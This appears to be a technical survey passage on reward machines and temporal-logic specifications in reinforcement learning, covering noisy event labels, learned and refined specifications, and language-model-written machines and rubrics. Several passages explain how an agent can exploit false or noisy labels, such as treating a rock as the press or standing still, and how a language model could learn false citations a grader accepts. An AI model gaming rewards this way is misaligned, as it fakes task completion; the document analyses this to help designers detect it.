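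A version that replays each run backwards, from end to start, converged on all nine benchmarks, while Palasamudram and colleagues' program kept its error below 0.01 on only two within 36 hours. Quasar needed only 5 to 215 samples on the six benchmarks where the correct answer is 1, but these results need careful interpretation. Its first update for each state and action copies the value of the next state, so a single successful run can set the estimate at the start to 1. It needed about ten thousand samples where the correct answer was 0.55 and about ten million where it was 0.5. The comparison also measures errors in the estimated value, but Palasamudram and colleagues' program often finds an optimal policy long before its value bounds close.

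Without backward replay, Quasar failed on the benchmarks with distant goals. On one with a goal at least 76 steps away, its value estimate for the start state was still 0 after 280 million samples, when it should have been 1. Every training run had reached the goal, but the value moved back towards the start state extremely slowly. The convergence theorem covers Quasar both with and without backward replay.

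### Restricting or changing the specification

Some agents can't restart after a failure and have to learn in one endless run. Kazemi and colleagues translate specifications into average rewards for this setting, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other. A reward machine normally breaks this condition, because it can't return to "nothing done" after recording that the paper has been made. Kazemi and colleagues build reward machines that preserve the condition and prove that learning converges. Their method covers only absolute liveness specifications, such as "infinitely often b", which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, so it can't handle a permanent ban on lava.

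*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) also restricts the specification, to goals that must recur under a single constraint. It gives near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed by a learner that can try any action in any state, and leaves general ω-regular specifications to later work. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to such learners too, so these bounds must depend on more than the size of the environment.

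The designer can also put the discount into the logic, so that "eventually b" is worth less the later b happens. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) examines this approach and uses the same discount factor for every temporal operator, to avoid policies that need infinite memory. The specification and the agent's objective then both favor speed, so on the lava map with γ = 0.99, the short route becomes the correct answer. A user who wanted the safest route has to specify it some other way.

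## Errors in the specification and in event detection

The guarantees so far apply only to the specification as written, and they assume that every event label is correct. If the specification or a label is wrong, a translation that preserves optimality still trains the wrong behaviour. For example, a designer might join the book and the map with a plain "and" but want two sheets of paper instead of one. The designer could not find this mistake from any theorem about the reward.

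### One false label

Suppose a camera supplies the labels for the book task, and its software mistakes a rock near the cane for the press. The agent visits the cane, which puts the machine in state (1, 0), and then walks to the rock. The label "press" becomes true, and the machine moves to (2, 0), which means the paper has been made. No transition reverses this step, so later correct labels don't undo the mistake. Once the agent has visited the hide, the tannery and the table, the machine gives a reward of 1, although there is no book.

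If the rock is closer than the press and γ is below 1, this route has a higher return than the real one. The best policy for the derived reward then satisfies the specification with probability zero.

An agent can exploit random errors too. Suppose each of the five station labels is falsely true at 2% of steps, while the lava label is always right. An agent that never leaves its starting square reaches "done" after about 190 steps on average, and within 1,000 steps in more than 99.99% of runs. On the earlier map, where the only route ends in lava six times out of ten, taking that route gives an expected return of about 0.4 with γ = 1, while standing still gives almost 1. With correct labels, the same γ made the expected return equal to the satisfaction probability.

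Errors also build up as a task grows. If the agent's detector gets each necessary event right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance of a correct record is

- 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 for the five events of the book task
- 0.98⁸¹ ≈ 0.19 for the 81 events at the bottom of a four-level task with three sub-tasks at each level.

To get all 81 events right nine times out of ten, the detector would need an error rate below about 0.13% per event.

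These figures count one possible error per event, but a detector runs at every step. In tests on an 8 × 8 grid, *RM-VLM* flipped each label with a probability of 2% per step and treated the results as correct. The machine ended up in a wrong state in 46% of episodes on a task with six objects to visit, and in 37% on a task with three objects to visit and others to avoid. With a flip probability of 0.5%, these rates were 15% and 11%, respectively.

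### Learning a machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, models each event detector as a yes-or-no sensor with known error rates. Even an accurate sensor can be wrong about a third of the time when it reports an event. In the paper's example, two of the 108 squares in an office have a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time on every square. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the office, it would report coffee correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so the probability that a report of coffee is true is only 0.65.

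The paper expresses its noise levels as this kind of probability, so "80% confidence" means that four in five reports are true. In the example office, a coffee sensor would have to be right on about 99.5% of visits to reach that level.

The paper's method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing a single state, and the policy takes these probabilities as input. The reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure.

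The agent also learns the reward machine. From each recorded run, Prob-IRM draws ten versions of what may have happened, including each label with the probability that it was real. A logic-based learner then looks for a short machine consistent with most of these versions. Each version the machine fails to explain adds a penalty, which is smaller for rarer versions. The learner can therefore ignore an occasional sensor error instead of adding transitions to explain it. If the machine's estimates differ too much from how runs ended, the learner searches again.

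This last step assumes that the agent knows for certain whether a run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, perhaps because a person is watching. In the book task, someone would have to check whether there is a book. The false press would then show up as a series of runs in which the machine reached "done" but the task did not succeed.

The main tests used three office tasks and three tasks that involved touching moving coloured balls. In most tests, only the sensor for the first event was noisy. The agent with learned machines did about as well as one with handwritten machines, except on the longest office task at 80% confidence, where one difficult random seed lowered the average. An earlier learner that treated every label as correct did well on five of the six tasks without noise, but much worse with noise. An agent with a recurrent neural network and no machine solved none of the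 office tasks, though it slowly learned two of the three ball tasks.

Task length was a bigger problem. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Their performance began to fall with four places and dropped drastically with five, which is the number of events in the book task. According to the paper, this happens because error-free records of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each of the five reports is independently right 80% of the time, only about a third of successful runs have a correct record.

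When classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated sensors, even the agent with the correct, handwritten machine learned a suboptimal policy for the coffee task.

The probabilities can also become overconfident, because an agent that stays on one square gets the same unreliable report repeatedly and the method treats each report as new evidence. In the example, the probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new. Since the reward depends on such increases, an agent could in principle earn some reward by waiting. According to the paper, repeated reports had little practical effect, but errors did accumulate when all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy. In that case, the handwritten machine sometimes ended runs too early, and a learned machine that moved more slowly towards success did better.

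### Doing without a labelling function

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, from March 2026, applies its numerical conditions directly to the environment's raw state, so it needs no separate labelling function. Instead of "cane", the book machine might use

2 ≤ x < 3 and 4 ≤ y < 5.

For every input, exactly one of the formulas on the transitions out of a machine state must be true. If the coordinates are exact, no detector can make a mistake, and a reader can see exactly what counts as reaching the cane.

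However, the formula is correct for only one map. If the cane moves, the machine rewards a visit to an empty square. And if the agent sees only camera images, no variable x gives its position, so someone still has to build a detector.

The paper's second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine from the environment's rewards. It starts with a one-state machine and uses it to predict the reward at every step. When a prediction is wrong, LSRM stores the run, and a constraint solver finds a machine with as few states as possible that fits all the stored runs. The designer can supply the formulas, or only templates such as a box with unknown edges. In the grid versions of the test tasks, LSRM learned optimal policies. In a continuous office, it learned good policies, but some box edges were slightly off, such as 6.0005 instead of 6.

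LSRM needs an environment that already gives the right rewards, so it can reveal the structure of an existing reward, but someone still has to specify that reward.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use neither labels nor rewards. They assume that an expert does the task well and that the learner can observe the expert's policy. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, halfway between the cane and the press, the expert heads for the cane after one history and for the press after the other. The learner searches for labels and a machine that explain all such differences.

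They prove that histories of up to |S|·u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. On the 7 × 7 map, the agent can be on 49 squares and face four directions, so |S| is 49 × 4 = 196. With the book machine's 11 states, the bound is 196 × 11² ≈ 24,000 steps, and there are far too many possible histories of that length to try them all. An active version of the method therefore chooses which histories to extend. Even with complete data, the result may differ from the original machine, because different machines can produce the same behaviour.

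### Refining a specification that is too coarse

Labels can also be correct but too broad to guide learning. On the map with two presses, "press" is true at both, but only press B has a safe route to the hide. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, built AutoSpec to narrow such specifications automatically. It works with algorithms like DiRL, which turn a specification into a graph of regions and train a policy for each edge. When a policy's success rate stays below a chosen threshold, AutoSpec collects runs and tries four changes in order:

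1. **SeqRefine** narrows the regions. It reduces the target to the part that successful runs reached, and removes the area where runs failed from the safe region.
2. **AddRefine** adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. **PastRefine** separates starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful ones.
4. **OrRefine** adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

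AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold. On the map with two presses, PastRefine could separate press A from press B and keep only B. The policy for the previous edge would then have to reach press B.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every refinement is sound, meaning any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. In the example, a run that makes paper at press B has also made paper at a press. The reverse doesn't hold, so a refinement can rule out good runs and lower the best achievable satisfaction probability. No refinement algorithm can be both sound and complete, because even checking whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability is undecidable in general continuous environments.

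Soundness doesn't protect against false labels either. If the pale rock counts as a press and most successful runs end there, SeqRefine may narrow "press" to the area around the rock. This refinement would be sound relative to the labels but remove the real press from the task.

In the tests, Ambadkar and colleagues combined AutoSpec with DiRL on a map of 100 rooms, with a specification that had several alternative routes. The estimated success rate rose from nearly 0% to about 60%. On randomly generated maps it rose from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds. They also tested some of the changes separately:

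| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | SeqRefine | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | SeqRefine | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points can't reach the goal | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

The last gain is hard to interpret, because leaving out hopeless starting points raises the success rate even if the policy doesn't improve.

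AutoSpec failed with another algorithm, LSTS, which spread its training over all edges at once. Several edges had no successful runs, and AutoSpec builds its refinements from successful runs, so it can only improve a sub-task that the agent sometimes completes.

### Machines written by language models

A language model can write the specification from an ordinary description of the task. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses such models to turn a description and an image into a reward machine. It also gives the policy a numerical representation of each machine state's description, so that the policy can reuse skills. According to *RM-VLM*, *ARM-FM* gets its labelling functions from the environment's source code. This can give exact labels in a simulator, but it can't be done in a real workshop, which has no source code.

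*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to split the task into short sub-tasks so that each reward is simpler to write. It argues that earlier methods, which had a model write reward code for the whole task, produced complex functions and often needed human feedback or a long search. Splitting the task may help, but generated code can still contain the faults of hand-written bonuses, such as rewarding the same sub-goal twice.

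*RM-VLM*, from November 2026, uses a language model to write the reward machine and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assign the labels. The researchers had the language model write ten machines for each of 12 tasks. When it also had to choose the event labels, 114 of the 120 machines matched an expert's. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that could apply at once.

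With the expert's labels, all 120 machines were correct when the model wrote a small machine for each independent sub-task and a program combined them. When the model wrote one machine for the whole task, 87 were correct. Most of the failures were on robot tasks whose sub-tasks could be done in several orders, which is also the difficult part of "paper and leather". The model seems better at describing sub-tasks than at combining their states, which a compiler can do exactly.

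The labels were less reliable. On the coloured grid they were 99.6% accurate overall. Even so, about one reported circle in nine was false, because the agent was on a circle in only 4% of images. In images of a robot arm, accuracy fell to 85.7% and varied widely between labels:

| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
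| Window is unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer is open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window is fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The researchers then trained a small network on these labels. On the grid, the network was almost perfectly accurate, better than the labels themselves, presumably because the errors in the labels were scattered. For the open window, its accuracy was 58.3%, apparently because it had learned the vision model's mistakes.

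Like Prob-IRM, RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state, but it also uses facts about the environment. For example, a locked drawer can't open, and every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape. If the vision model detects "red" but no shape, the detection is probably wrong. In a worked example, the probability that the agent has not yet reached a red object stays at 94% after such a detection. If the model detects "red" and "circle" together, the probability of success rises to 84%.

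These facts helped considerably on some tasks. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Labels taken at face value | Probabilities from labels alone | Probabilities with facts added | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |
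| Visit six grid objects, with 2% label flips | 55% | 0% | 79% | not tested |

On the robot tasks, the version with added facts also used machines with extra states, such as "unlocked", so the gain doesn't come from the probabilities alone. The zero in the last row shows that keeping probabilities is not always safer than trusting the labels. Switching to a different learning algorithm with the same labels raised the success rate for closing and locking from 53% to 92%, so the effect of an error also depends on the algorithm.

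Experts wrote the machines and label sets for all these policies, so the researchers tested the automatic writing of machines and policy learning only separately. They also needed some correctly labelled runs to estimate the vision model's error rates.

### Nested rubrics

Developers also train language models on writing and other work that has no simple test for success. They often base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade the work. In a nested rubric, each criterion can have criteria of its own. A simple way to combine the grades is to give each parent criterion the weighted average of its children's grades.

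Unlike "and", this rule gives credit for partial success. As with average progress in the earlier fork example, the policy with the highest score may never complete the task. If a rubric for the book task gives equal weight to paper, leather and the final visit to the table, a policy that always makes both products but never the book scores 2/3, while one that makes the book in 60% of runs and achieves nothing in the rest scores 0.6. Maximising a weighted average can be a sensible goal, but it doesn't preserve optimality for a task that requires every criterion.

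Averaging criteria tolerates noisy grades better than requiring all of them. With 81 equally weighted criteria at the bottom of four levels and a 2% chance of error in each grade, a perfect piece of work scores about 0.98 on average, and usually between 0.95 and 1. A grader that requires all 81 criteria would reject the same work about four times out of five. A designer can make a few criteria compulsory and average the others, but errors still compound across the compulsory ones.

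This advantage doesn't apply to consistent errors. If the grader always accepts a confident but false citation, training can teach the model to write such citations, much as the agent learned to visit the rock.

### Checking the specification and the labels

Readable specifications are most useful for catching errors in the task's structure. A person can see from the book machine's 11 states that the paper must come before the table, or that one sheet counts for two products. A program can find conflicting transitions and compare two machines by the event sequences they accept. Neither check is possible with a reward learned as one large neural network. Shehab and colleagues warn, however, that writing the machine by hand is laborious and error-prone, and reading it gets harder as the number of states grows.

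The most damaging errors may not appear in the specification at all. A specification that uses the word "press" reads the same whether the detector recognises a press or a pale rock. In RM-VLM's tests, writing the reward machine was close to solved, but one of the labels it depended on was less accurate than always answering "no", and reading the machine alone would not have revealed this.

Separate labels still make these errors easier to trace. The researchers could measure each label on its own and see that the open window was the problem, which a single judgement of whether the task is complete would not have shown. A readable specification seems worth having, mainly because it divides the detection problem into parts that people can test.

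Such tests need a lot of data. If a detector misses 2% of visits to the press, a check of 100 visits has a 13% chance of finding no error. A check before training can also miss errors in squares the agent seldom visits at first, and training can then lead the agent to those squares. The designer therefore has to test the labels again on runs of the trained policy, and to check the result in a way that doesn't depend on the labels, such as looking for the book.
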